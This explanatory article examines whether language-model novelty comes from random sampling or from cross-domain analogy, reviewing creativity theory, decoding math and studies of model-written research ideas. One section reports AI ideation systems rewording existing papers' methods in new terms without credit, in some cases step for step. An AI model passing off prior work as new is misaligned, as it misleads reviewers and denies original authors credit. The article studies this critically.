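# Does novelty in language models come from random sampling or from cross-domain analogy?

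## What counts as a new idea, and what are the two explanations?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it then responds to a request, called a prompt, with answers, essays or code. People also ask such models for things that do not exist yet, such as product concepts, research proposals and mathematical proofs. Judges often find the results new, even though the models learned by predicting existing text. People offer two explanations for this. One is chance, since models usually pick their words partly at random and a random pick can lead to an unusual idea. The other is recombination, in which a model trained on text from every field joins distant ideas, sometimes by analogy.

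Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, asked people and language models to design a feature for an everyday product by borrowing a property from something unrelated. Given a backpack and a cactus, the models proposed a pack with tiny spines that condense moisture from the air as the wearer walks and channel it into an internal reservoir, for drinking and for cooling on long trips. Chance contributed to the novelty of this idea, possibly in two ways. The experimenters had paired the cactus with the backpack at random before the models generated anything, and the model's words were most likely sampled at random too. But the output also connected the way a cactus gets its water with the needs of a hiker, which nobody had done in the prompt.

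### From prompt to text

A model works with tokens, units of text that may be a whole word or part of one. Given a prompt, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. After "The dog barked at the", to take an example from Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". A separate rule then picks one token, the software adds it to the end of the text, and the computation starts again. If $c$ is the prompt and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is a product:

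$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the earlier tokens, so one unusual token early on changes the probabilities for the rest of the text. For example, once "condense" appears in a sentence about a backpack, "moisture" becomes a likely word.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which stay fixed once training ends. A separate rule uses these probabilities to pick each token. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so "Potter" follows "Harry" on some runs and "Truman" on others. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time. Raising a setting called temperature flattens the probabilities and makes sampling more random. Lowering it sharpens them, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as the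 temperature falls to zero (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026).

The choice of decoding rule does not determine whether the output is new. When Lemley and Cooper gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and decoded greedily, the model produced verbatim text from the first Harry Potter novel. The probabilities at that prompt favor the book's text so strongly that sampling would very often reproduce it too. At another prompt, the most probable continuation may be text that no author has ever written.

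### New to whom?

Whether an idea is new depends on whom it is new to. The best-known version of this distinction comes from the philosopher Margaret Boden. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, and distinguishes two kinds of novelty. An idea is P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and also H-creative (historically creative) if nobody has ever had it before. Her example in *Creativity in a Nutshell* is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl still did the imaginative work, so an explanation of how people come up with ideas has to cover her case as much as his.

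For a language model, the closest equivalent to "new to its maker" is absent from the training data. Checking whether an idea is "new to history" means searching the prior art, which is everything already public. Experiments very often use a third standard, whether the idea seems new to the judges, and the three can give different answers. For example, an idea first published after training ended may be new to the model even though it is already public. Liu and colleagues recruited 1,002 people online to rate how novel or unexpected each product idea seemed, on a five-point scale. Those ratings are a fair measure of what the public expects from a backpack, but they can't rule out that one that gathers water was patented years ago.

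Once the reference is fixed, an output is either novel or not. Originality is how far an output lies from what exists or from what judges expect, and each study measures it in its own way. Diversity is how much the outputs in a set differ from each other. A hundred inventions copied from a hundred expired patents are highly diverse, but none of them is new. If the set is instead a hundred copies of the cactus backpack, it contains at most one new idea.

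An original idea isn't necessarily useful. One participant in the same experiment took a pickle as inspiration and proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. Raters gave it 4.78 out of 5 for originality and 1.22 for utility. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) requires a scientific idea to be both novel and valuable. It argues that proposals are arbitrary if they lack value and redundant if they lack novelty.

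In an artificial setting, researchers can measure several of these at once. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, trained models on small puzzles with exact rules and scored a batch of outputs $T$ by

$$\frac{\text{number of distinct outputs in } T \text{ that are coherent and absent from the training set}}{|T|}$$

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 70 obey the rules, 40 of those 70 do not occur in the training set, and 25 of those 40 are distinct. The score is 0.25. Nagarajan and colleagues use "original" to mean novel relative to the training data. The score is strict, but it requires a training set small enough to search and a mechanical test of coherence. An experimenter who asks a model trained on much of the internet for a research idea has neither, which is why much of the evidence on real ideas relies on human ratings.

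### Combination, analogy and remote associations

Boden also sorted creativity by how the idea comes about. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image or a collage does. *Exploratory* creativity finds unnoticed possibilities within the rules of an accepted style or theory. Most working scientists and artists do this most of the time. *Transformational* creativity changes those rules. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring structure for benzene. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that the string could close into a ring, which made aromatic chemistry conceivable. Boden conceded that the border between exploratory and transformational creativity is vague, since even a trivial rule change permits something that was impossible before.

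The backpack is a combination. Shahhosseini and colleagues place most methods for generating scientific ideas with language models at the combinational or exploratory level, and say that transformation is still elusive. However, they assign these levels by reasoning about how each method works, and present them as tendencies.

In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest of her types of creativity for a computer. A machine could easily pair stored concepts "till kingdom come", but it lacked the general knowledge that lets people tell an apt pair from a pointless one. That argument is much weaker now, because three of the models in the backpack experiment learned from 15 to 18 trillion tokens each, which Liu and colleagues put at thousands of human lifetimes of language. Her other point holds up better. Ideas can come together by accident, like marbles shaken in a bag, but people value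 the result only if some intelligible path connects them.

Psychology has a fairly exact account of how analogy works. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, treats an analogy as the assertion that a system of relations from one domain (the source) also holds in another (the target). Her main example compares the atom to the solar system. The reader first matches the sun to the nucleus and the planets to the electrons. The reader then discards attributes, which describe a single object, such as the sun's yellow color. Relations between two or more objects can carry over, so the electron revolves around the nucleus as the planet revolves around the sun.

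Yet some relations drop out too. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planet, and only the difference in mass carries over. Gentner accounts for this with what she calls the systematicity principle, that people prefer relations belonging to a connected system over isolated ones. In the solar system, the gravitational force

$$F = \frac{G\, m_{\text{sun}}\, m_{\text{planet}}}{R^2}$$

ties attraction to mass and distance, and because the same force accelerates the lighter body more, the planet does the orbiting. The atom has a force law of the same form, with electric charges where the masses stood, and there too the lighter body goes round the heavier one. Temperature plays no part in either system.

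The backpack fits this scheme well. The design takes a chain of causes from the cactus, in which spines collect moisture, the moisture flows to a store, and the store supplies water in a dry place. It doesn't use the cactus's green color or the fact that it grows in the ground. Human participants given the same pairing proposed a thorny texture to deter thieves, which Liu and colleagues count as copying a surface feature. That classification seems a little harsh, since spines that keep thieves away do much the same job as spines that keep animals away. It suggests that telling the two kinds of mapping apart takes a lot of judgement.

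Gentner's theory concerns how people interpret an analogy once they have it, so we can identify an output as an analogy from its structure without knowing how the model produced it. Liu and colleagues note a similar limitation in their own results, because they saw only the finished ideas, not any mappings that a person or model may have considered and dropped.

*The associative basis of the creative process* (Mednick, 1962) offers an older theory of how distant ideas come to mind. It describes creative thinking in terms of associations and names three routes to a creative solution: serendipity, similarity, and mediation through a linking idea. *Revisiting Mednick’s Model on Creativity-Related Differences in Associative Hierarchies* (Benedek and Neubauer, 2013) quotes Mednick's definition, in which a useful combination is more creative the more remote its elements are from each other. Current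 studies measure this remoteness as semantic distance, usually computed from embeddings, which represent texts as points in a space where related meanings lie close together.

Mednick also had a theory of who is good at this. For most people, "table" calls up "chair" so strongly that few other words come to mind. He called this a steep hierarchy of associations. He supposed that creative people have flatter hierarchies, in which "leg" or "food" also has a decent chance of coming to mind. His Remote Associates Test asks for a word that links three others, such as "cheese" for "rat", "blue" and "cottage".

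A flat hierarchy resembles a language model at high temperature, but the theory did poorly when Benedek and Neubauer tested it directly. They had 150 students write down associations to six words for a minute each, and compared the most creative third with the least creative third. The two groups' hierarchies did not differ, but the more creative students produced more associations and more uncommon ones, which Benedek and Neubauer attribute to better access to the contents of memory. This result is about people and proves nothing about software, but it distinguishes what a memory holds from how someone retrieves it, and the two explanations for language models differ in a similar way.

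### The two explanations

According to the first explanation, novelty comes from the random draw and would not occur without it. On this view, the most probable continuation is the familiar one, but sampling sometimes picks a lower-ranked token, which takes the text somewhere the top-ranked tokens would not have led. Versions of this view are common in technical writing. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper against deterministic decoding, credits diversity in sampled outputs with better fluency, creativity and even correctness. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes greedy decoding as less creative and higher temperatures as more creative. But this description appears in a background passage, and the paper's own analyses use only greedy decoding, so it is better evidence of what people in the field believe than of what temperature does.

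According to the second explanation, the learned distribution already contains new combinations, and sampling only selects one of them. Plain sampling gives every token a probability above zero, so the distribution trivially contains every possible text, including gibberish. The claim is informative only if coherent new combinations are far more probable than arbitrary strings. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a description is 40 tokens long, drawing every token with equal probability would produce that description with probability $(10^{-5})^{40} = 10^{-200}$. A good idea can be worded in many ways, but far too few to make up for such a low probability. So even under the first explanation, random sampling chooses among continuations that training has made reasonably likely. The two explanations disagree about how low new ideas rank among those continuations.

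The puzzles of Nagarajan and colleagues are small examples of how a model's distribution can include something new. In one puzzle, a model sees triples made up of two "siblings" and their common "parent" in a hidden network. From the triples (a, b, P) and (c, d, P), it can learn that a, b, c and d are all children of P, and then produce (a, c, P), which never occurred in training. When Nagarajan and colleagues trained models with a meaningless random string in front of each example, the models gave new and coherent outputs even under greedy decoding. The string still introduced randomness, but the models did not need random sampling at the output.

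Both explanations can hold at once. Suppose a prompt can lead to three backpack ideas, with invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and treat each idea as a single token. Greedy decoding always gives the first idea. If that idea is new, a process with no randomness has produced a new idea, but every later run only repeats it. Ten random draws have a 97 percent chance of including the second idea at least once. Now suppose the only new idea has a probability of 0.001. Greedy decoding never reaches it, while a thousand random draws find it about 63 percent of the time, and an observer would credit chance even though the mechanism is the same in both cases.

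### Three tests

Experiments can pull the explanations apart by changing one thing at a time.

1. **Vary the randomness with the input fixed.** An experimenter runs the same prompt at several temperatures or under greedy decoding. If the draw supplies the novelty, single outputs should become more familiar as randomness falls. If single outputs stay about as original and only the differences between them shrink, the novelty was in the distribution already.
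2. **Vary the source material with the randomness fixed.** Source material means the concepts or paper summaries that a model receives as inspiration, such as the cactus. The temperature stays the same, so a difference in average originality has to come from the material and what the model does with it.
3. **Replace well-chosen distant material with randomly chosen material.** If material that someone picked for its relation to the problem does better, the relation matters, as the analogy account requires. If random material does just as well, it may be acting as a mere jolt, one more way to add noise. A tie is hard to interpret all the same, because a model can build a proper analogy on a concept that came up by lot, as happened with the cactus.

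A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting on a large Qwen model and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The differences came from rounding. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This slightly changes the sums, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. When the engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Rounding matters more for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources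 of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences in the early tokens can lead such a model to a different chain of thought, even under greedy decoding.

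## Do model-written research ideas stay new when experts check them?

It makes sense to check that model outputs contain novelty before asking where it comes from. Research ideas are a good test case because specialists know much of what others in their field have tried, and someone can carry out an idea and see the result. Several groups have tested model-written ideas with experts since 2024, and their results depend heavily on what they asked the experts to do.

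### A blind comparison from 2024

The best-known experiment, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing their source. Some did both, but nobody reviewed their own idea. The reviewers were given three sets of 49 ideas. People wrote the first set, and a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other two. The second set contained the ideas the system ranked highest, and the third contained those the paper's first author picked by hand as the best of the system's output. The model dates from mid-2024, so the scores describe an early system rather than current ones.

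Without controls, reviewers could have scored the topic or the prose rather than the idea. A model might prefer safer topics than people do, for example, and reviewers might find those dull. Si and colleagues therefore fixed seven topics, all about prompting techniques, such as wording requests to reduce social bias or factual errors. Each time a person chose a topic, the system wrote an idea on the same one. All the ideas followed the same template, and a language model then rewrote them in a uniform style. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human ideas from the model's were right half the time, no better than guessing.

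Length was the one visible difference left after the controls. The system's proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, which may have helped the system a little. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts choose between pairs of model-written proposals. When the two systems had similar ratings, the longer proposal won 53 to 59 percent of the time.

The system first searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to 120 papers on the topic and ranked them. It then asked the model for 4,000 short ideas per topic, supplying six worked examples and ten papers drawn at random from the top of the ranking. About 95 percent of the ideas were near-duplicates. The rest went into a five-round tournament, in which the model compared proposals two at a time. On real conference submissions, the model had picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4 percent of the time.

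The system relied on chance, since it sampled repeatedly and chose papers at random. It also relied on source material, though from the topic itself rather than a distant field. Any novelty the reviewers saw could have come from chance or from the source material, and the final selection must have helped.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the average novelty score was 4.84 for the human ideas, 5.64 for the system's own selection and 5.81 for the hand-picked set. The human ideas scored slightly higher on feasibility, at 6.61 against 6.34 and 6.44, but differences that small could easily be chance. The novelty gap remained when Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each idea first, and when they compared each reviewer's average for model ideas with the same reviewer's average for human ones. The second comparison removes the effect of lenient reviewers, and in it the system's own selection scored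 0.94 points higher. The gap looks real but moderate. The 0.8-point difference between the average scores for the system's own selection and the human ideas is less than half the standard deviation of individual reviews, which was about 1.8 points.

The human ideas weren't the researchers' best, either. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they placed it around the top 43 percent of their own past ideas. The study thus compared ideas selected from thousands of model attempts with a single, fairly ordinary attempt by each researcher. That comparison is reasonable for deciding whether to use such a system, but less so for judging whether models or people are more original.

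Reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half to pick the top and bottom quarter of all ideas. The other half agreed 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a similar exercise in 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, agreement was 66 percent.

### How steady is a rating?

Disagreement between two reviewers may just reflect different tastes. A stricter test is whether one person gives the same idea the same score twice. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, ran that test on 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University. Each researcher filled in two surveys, typically about three weeks apart. Each survey contained six ideas written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and one human-written idea that the team took from a published paper close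 to the participant's field. The human-written idea was the same in both surveys, and participants didn't know that anything would repeat. They rated each idea nine ways, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

For overall quality, on a scale from 0 to 10, the test-retest reliability was 0.586. This figure, an intraclass correlation, is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

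where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance that comes from lasting differences between participants' ratings, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance that comes from participants changing their own scores. In other words, about 41 percent of the variation came from people disagreeing with themselves. The estimate rests on a single repeated idea per person, so it is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.76. Ratings of originality were about as steady, at 0.60 on a related measure.

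Zhang and colleagues interpret their results as drift in scientists' standards, but the evidence for drift is weak. The average score of the repeated idea rose by only 0.44 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The evidence that individual raters are inconsistent is stronger.

By their estimate, a single rating has a standard error of 1.585 points. If the reviewers in the 2024 study were about as inconsistent, this source of error alone would give the average of three reviews a standard error of about 0.9 points, but the average of the 109 reviews that the system's own selection received a standard error of only about 0.15 points. A gap of 0.8 points between whole groups is therefore probably too large to be explained by this kind of noise, but two or three reviews are too few to establish that a particular idea is novel. Averaging also doesn't reduce errors that all reviewers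 share, such as not knowing the paper an idea came from.

The Duke surveys could also help test cross-domain recombination. GPT-4o wrote each idea from a pair of papers, one a recent work by the participant or their advisor and the other a highly cited paper. The highly cited paper came from the same department in half of the pairs and from a different department in the other half. Each survey included the three top-ranked ideas of each kind, but Zhang and colleagues report the ratings of all six together, so we don't know whether participants found the cross-department ideas more original. The survey responses are published, so someone else may be able to find out.

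### After a hundred hours of work

A rating of a proposal is partly a prediction of how the project would turn out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested such predictions by having 43 researchers carry out ideas from the 2024 study, 19 written by people and 24 by the system. Each researcher named preferred topics and then received an idea at random, without learning its source. The researchers had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and wrote up their results in a short paper. They could change experimental details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers. The table gives the average scores, on a 1–10 scale, before and after the work.

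| | Human ideas: before | after | change | Model ideas: before | after | change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores fell significantly more for the model ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The researchers received their ideas at random, so the drop isn't regression to the mean from selecting top-scoring ideas.

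In the final comparison, the model ideas scored lower than the human ideas on every measure, but with one average score per idea, none of the differences is statistically significant (for novelty, p = 0.59). If each review counts as a separate data point, the human ideas rate significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall score, but not on novelty, where they averaged 4.93 and the model ideas 4.73. So the follow-up supports the claim that the models' lead in novelty disappeared, but not the stronger claim that the human ideas were more novel.

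Expected effectiveness would naturally fall once someone had run the experiments, because reviewers in the first study often assumed that a method would work, while reviewers in the second could see whether it had. The fall in novelty is more surprising, because failing doesn't make a method less new.

One possible reason is that the second group of reviewers could judge novelty better. They had a finished paper and its code, which may have made a familiar method easier to recognize, and they spent an average of 52.5 minutes on a review, compared with 32 minutes in 2024. Another is that novelty scores partly reflect general enthusiasm. In the 2024 reviews, novelty and excitement had a correlation of 0.72. In *Ideation Arena*, the ratings of different models on all dimensions, including novelty and feasibility, had correlations above 0.95. A disappointing result could therefore lower a project's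 novelty score along with its other scores. Similarly, some of the original lead may have come from enthusiasm for ambitious plans.

One model proposal, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", planned to have native speakers and cultural experts rate the outputs, which a reviewer in the first study singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out replaced those raters with a language model to save time and money. Researchers made the same change to six of the 24 model ideas and to none of the human ones. When Si and colleagues removed those six, the model ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, so the change accounts for only a small part of the drop.

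Both studies cover only prompting research, which took few resources to test and was popular in 2024. Ideas in fields that need large datasets or new model training might do better or worse when carried out.

### Looking for the originals

In both of these studies, reviewers judged novelty mostly from what they knew or chose to look up. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 NLP experts to assume that each model-written document was plagiarized and to search for its source. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals from a scaled-down version of the 2024 system, which generated 500 candidate ideas per topic instead of 4,000; four example proposals that the 2024 study had published; and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that writes whole research papers. Only sources available by April 2024 counted, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training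 data ended then.

The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the method matched step for step with existing methods in one or two closely related papers. A 4 meant a significant part of the method was "a mix-and-match from two-to-three prior works", and a 1 meant the proposal was completely novel. Gupta and Pruthi treated scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and wrote to the suspected sources' authors to ask whether they agreed.

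The source authors confirmed 12 documents, seven with a score of 5 and five with a score of 4, or 24 percent of the total. The figure rises to 36 percent with the cases in which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the source authors. Of the remaining documents, 16 partially overlapped with existing methods, 14 had only slight similarities, and two seemed completely original. The examples that the systems' developers had chosen to present did worse than the new proposals. Five of the 14 chosen examples were confirmed cases, compared with seven of the 36 new proposals.

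One of the five, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", came from the 2024 study itself. It proposed a way to estimate how unsure a language model is of its answers. The experts matched it part by part to a 2023 paper, "Generating with Confidence", whose authors agreed with the match. The proposal used different terms for the same things. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" (a table of how strongly the points in a network are connected) became a "resonance graph". The 2024 reviewers were well informed but had not noticed the overlap.

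The 24 percent figure could be too high or too low. The experts had instructions to find plagiarism, which may have led them to overreport it, and in four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more. The experts may also have missed sources in the time available, which would make the figure an undercount. The bigger problem is that Gupta and Pruthi didn't run the same search on human-written proposals. Researchers also reinvent existing methods without knowing it, and nobody knows how many of the 49 human ideas from 2024 would have failed this test.

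The two failing scores also have different implications for where novelty comes from. A document scored 5 contains little or nothing new, while one scored 4 recombines parts of two or three earlier methods, as many respectable papers do. Failing to credit those sources matters for academic honesty, but the combination itself may be new. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) makes a similar distinction in passing, describing Gupta and Pruthi's target as plagiarism rather than novelty. On a strict reading that counts only the 5s, the search shows that at least 14 percent of the documents were old ideas in new words.

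Automated checks did badly. The 2024 system searched Semantic Scholar for papers similar to each proposal and had the model compare the proposal with the closest ten. This check removed only about 1 percent of proposals, and the documents that later scored 5 had passed it. To see where such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write plagiarized proposals from 480 real papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each detected the copying about 89 percent of the time when given both the proposal and its source. When they first had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, Claude succeeded in 51.3 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 68.5 percent. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, an academic search system that covers 45 million papers, caught none of the 36 proposals they received.

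So the hard part is finding the copied paper among millions, since recognizing it afterwards is fairly easy. The test was also easier than checking real proposals, because each fake deliberately copied a single paper. It included no original proposals, so it doesn't measure how often these checks would wrongly flag one as copied.

### Newer models and automated judges

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the 2024 comparison with newer models. Six models wrote research proposals based on literature published through 2025. Eleven reviewers then read 96 of the proposals mixed with 96 real papers from 2026, without knowing which were which. The reviewers did not score novelty separately, and the closest measure was contribution. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 45 for contribution and the papers averaged 54. The gap was widest for expected success,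 where the proposals averaged 50 and the papers 71. However, proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 64 for contribution, higher than the papers.

The human ideas were much stronger here than in the 2024 study, which may help explain the apparent reversal. Published papers are the ideas that survived, whereas most of the human ideas in 2024 were a few hours old. Most of the six models were also small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so we can't infer from their scores how well the strongest models would do. The blinding was also imperfect, as reviewers labeled 86 percent of the proposals as AI-generated, along with 39 percent of the papers. If they gave lower scores to whatever they thought was machine-written, that would account for some of the gap.

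Zhong and colleagues also checked whether proposals that resembled no 2026 paper were good ideas that everyone else had missed. On average, reviewers rated these proposals almost the same for contribution as those that did resemble one (45.1 versus 45.5), but lower for expected success (47 versus 54). With 48 proposals in each group, the evidence is suggestive at best, but it gives no sign that the more unusual proposals were more valuable.

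*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested only research questions, which reviewers can compare without judging a whole method. The researchers gave models the earlier work that a recent computer science paper had built on and asked for five questions worth studying. For 50 papers, two experts then compared the best of five questions by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the paper's own question. One expert found the paper's question less obvious in 78 percent of cases and preferred the model's in 14 percent. For the other expert, the figures were 56 and 38 percent. The papers' questions had an advantage, because a language model had reconstructed them from the finished papers, with the benefit of hindsight.

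The experts complained that many of the model's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. But GPT-5.5's questions were slightly farther from those papers than the authors' questions were, as measured by text embeddings (for questions with a single background paper, the average similarity was 0.590 for GPT-5.5 and 0.612 for the authors). Greater semantic distance didn't mean less obvious questions in this case, which is a reason for caution about studies that use distance to measure originality.

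Language models judging the same 50 pairs reached the opposite conclusion from the experts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose GPT-5.5's question in 82 percent of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose it in 52 percent. The judging format also made a large difference. Across the whole collection, both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the authors' in 27 percent of cases when they scored questions one at a time, and in 49 percent when they saw them side by side.

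Other work from 2026 also found model judges unreliable, though not always in the same direction. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested models on 1,381 research ideas with expert ratings and found that they gave scores near the middle of the scale and avoided rating anything highly novel. Models that reason at length before answering did somewhat better. In *HindSight* (2026), ideas that a model judge rated as more novel were less likely to match papers that researchers later published (a correlation of −0.29). That result is ambiguous, because few people would publish a truly unexpected idea soon afterwards. Even so, a novelty score from a language model alone deserves much less weight than an expert's.

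### New in which sense?

The 2024 study is evidence that the model's ideas were new to the judges. Specialists who spent half an hour on a proposal found the model's ideas newer than their colleagues' ordinary ideas. The execution study also measured whether ideas were new to the judges, but its judges were better informed, and they found the model ideas about as new as the human ones. The Duke study addresses how far to trust a single rating, not whether the ideas were new.

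Of these experiments, only Gupta and Pruthi's search bears directly on novelty in Boden's historical sense, meaning that nobody has had the idea before. The search stopped at the model's training cutoff, so it also comes closest to checking the ideas against the training data, though that data may not have included every source paper. Thirty of the 50 documents had slight or partial similarities to known methods but no clear original. Their novelty is modest and looks more like recombining nearby material than connecting distant fields. None of these experiments compared outputs at different temperatures, so they don't establish whether this novelty depended on chance.

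## What does a higher temperature do to novelty?

If novelty comes from random sampling, more randomness should produce more novelty. Temperature is the obvious setting to change, and people often describe it as the parameter that makes a language model creative.

### What the setting changes

For each token $i$ in its vocabulary, a model first computes a score $z_i$, known as a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The temperature $T$ enters by dividing every logit:

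$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, sampling uses the probabilities the model learned. Sampling at any other temperature raises each of those probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. A temperature of 2 raises each probability to the power of one half (its square root), which gives 0.837, 0.447 and 0.316. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities instead, which gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 after the same division.

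Changing the temperature doesn't change which token is most probable, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order. It changes only the ratios between the probabilities. The first token is 7 times as likely as the third at a temperature of 1, 49 times at 0.5, and 2.6 times at 2. A higher temperature therefore makes every lower-ranked token more likely relative to the first, without adding information about which continuations are good.

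A higher temperature can still make a rare idea much more likely. Suppose a single token decides between a familiar idea, with a probability of 0.999, and a new one, with a probability of 0.001. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the new idea's probability to about 0.031, so it should appear about once in 33 runs instead of once in 1,000.

The catch is that the same flattening applies to every other token, and most tokens don't decide between ideas. Suppose that at the higher temperature each token has a 1 percent chance of derailing the text, and that a derailed text never recovers. A text of 300 tokens then stays intact with probability

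$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

Of 1,000 runs at a temperature of 2, about 31 would contain the new idea, but only one or two of those would stay coherent to the end. At a temperature of 1, we would expect one success in 1,000 runs if they all stayed coherent, so the higher temperature would hardly help. If the risk of derailing were 0.1 percent per token, about 23 of the 31 would stay coherent, making the higher temperature well worth using. These numbers are invented, and real texts often recover from an odd word, but the example shows that the value of a high temperature depends heavily on how often it causes errors.

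### Cutting off the tail

Errors become common at high temperatures because a vocabulary contains so many unsuitable tokens. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, ten sensible ones might share 99 percent of the probability equally, with all the others sharing the last 1 percent equally. The unsuitable tokens' combined share would then grow to 50 percent at a temperature of 1.5 and 91 percent at 2. An even spread is the worst case, so a real model should do better, but its unsuitable tokens still gain probability as the temperature rises.

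Two common settings make a high temperature less likely to produce unsuitable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. With $k = 50$ in the example above, 40 unsuitable tokens would remain, but at a temperature of 2 their combined probability would be only 0.4 percent. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value $p$, such as 0.9. The group is small when one or two tokens hold most of the probability and large when many continuations are plausible.

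Top-k sampling also limits the effect of temperature. Temperature never changes the ranking of the candidates, so the same 50 are available after a given stretch of text at every setting. With nucleus sampling, a higher temperature can let in more candidates if the software applies the temperature before it makes the cut. A temperature of 2 can therefore produce lively text in one study and gibberish in another, depending on the other settings.

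### Stories and uses for a fork

In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's 2023 model Llama 2-Chat 70B a single prompt, "Write a story." They tried seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2, with top-k set to 50 because the text would otherwise have deteriorated quickly. They compared the results with the story that greedy decoding produces.

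Peeperkorn and colleagues first generated 100 stories at each temperature and compared their embeddings. At higher temperatures, the stories were on average slightly less similar to the story from greedy decoding, but the regions they covered largely overlapped. The wording already differed a lot from the greedy story at temperatures below 1, and raising the temperature above 1 did not clearly increase the difference. They conclude that a higher temperature produces variety in fewer samples but does not give access to a larger part of the model's distribution. The top-k setting may have contributed to this result because it kept the list of candidate tokens fixed at each step.

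Then 36 people, most with little or no experience of writing or reviewing stories, each rated five stories on five-point scales. Novelty ratings rose by 0.308 points for each unit of temperature, or about 0.6 points over the whole range. The standard error was 0.138, so the true slope could plausibly be between about 0.04 and 0.58. The stories also became harder to follow, by 0.24 points per unit. Ratings of how typical each text was as a story didn't change significantly.

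This was a small experiment with one model and one prompt. The raters read only 31 stories, five for each temperature except the lowest, which had one because the model produced almost nothing but the greedy text. They agreed less about novelty than about anything else they rated.

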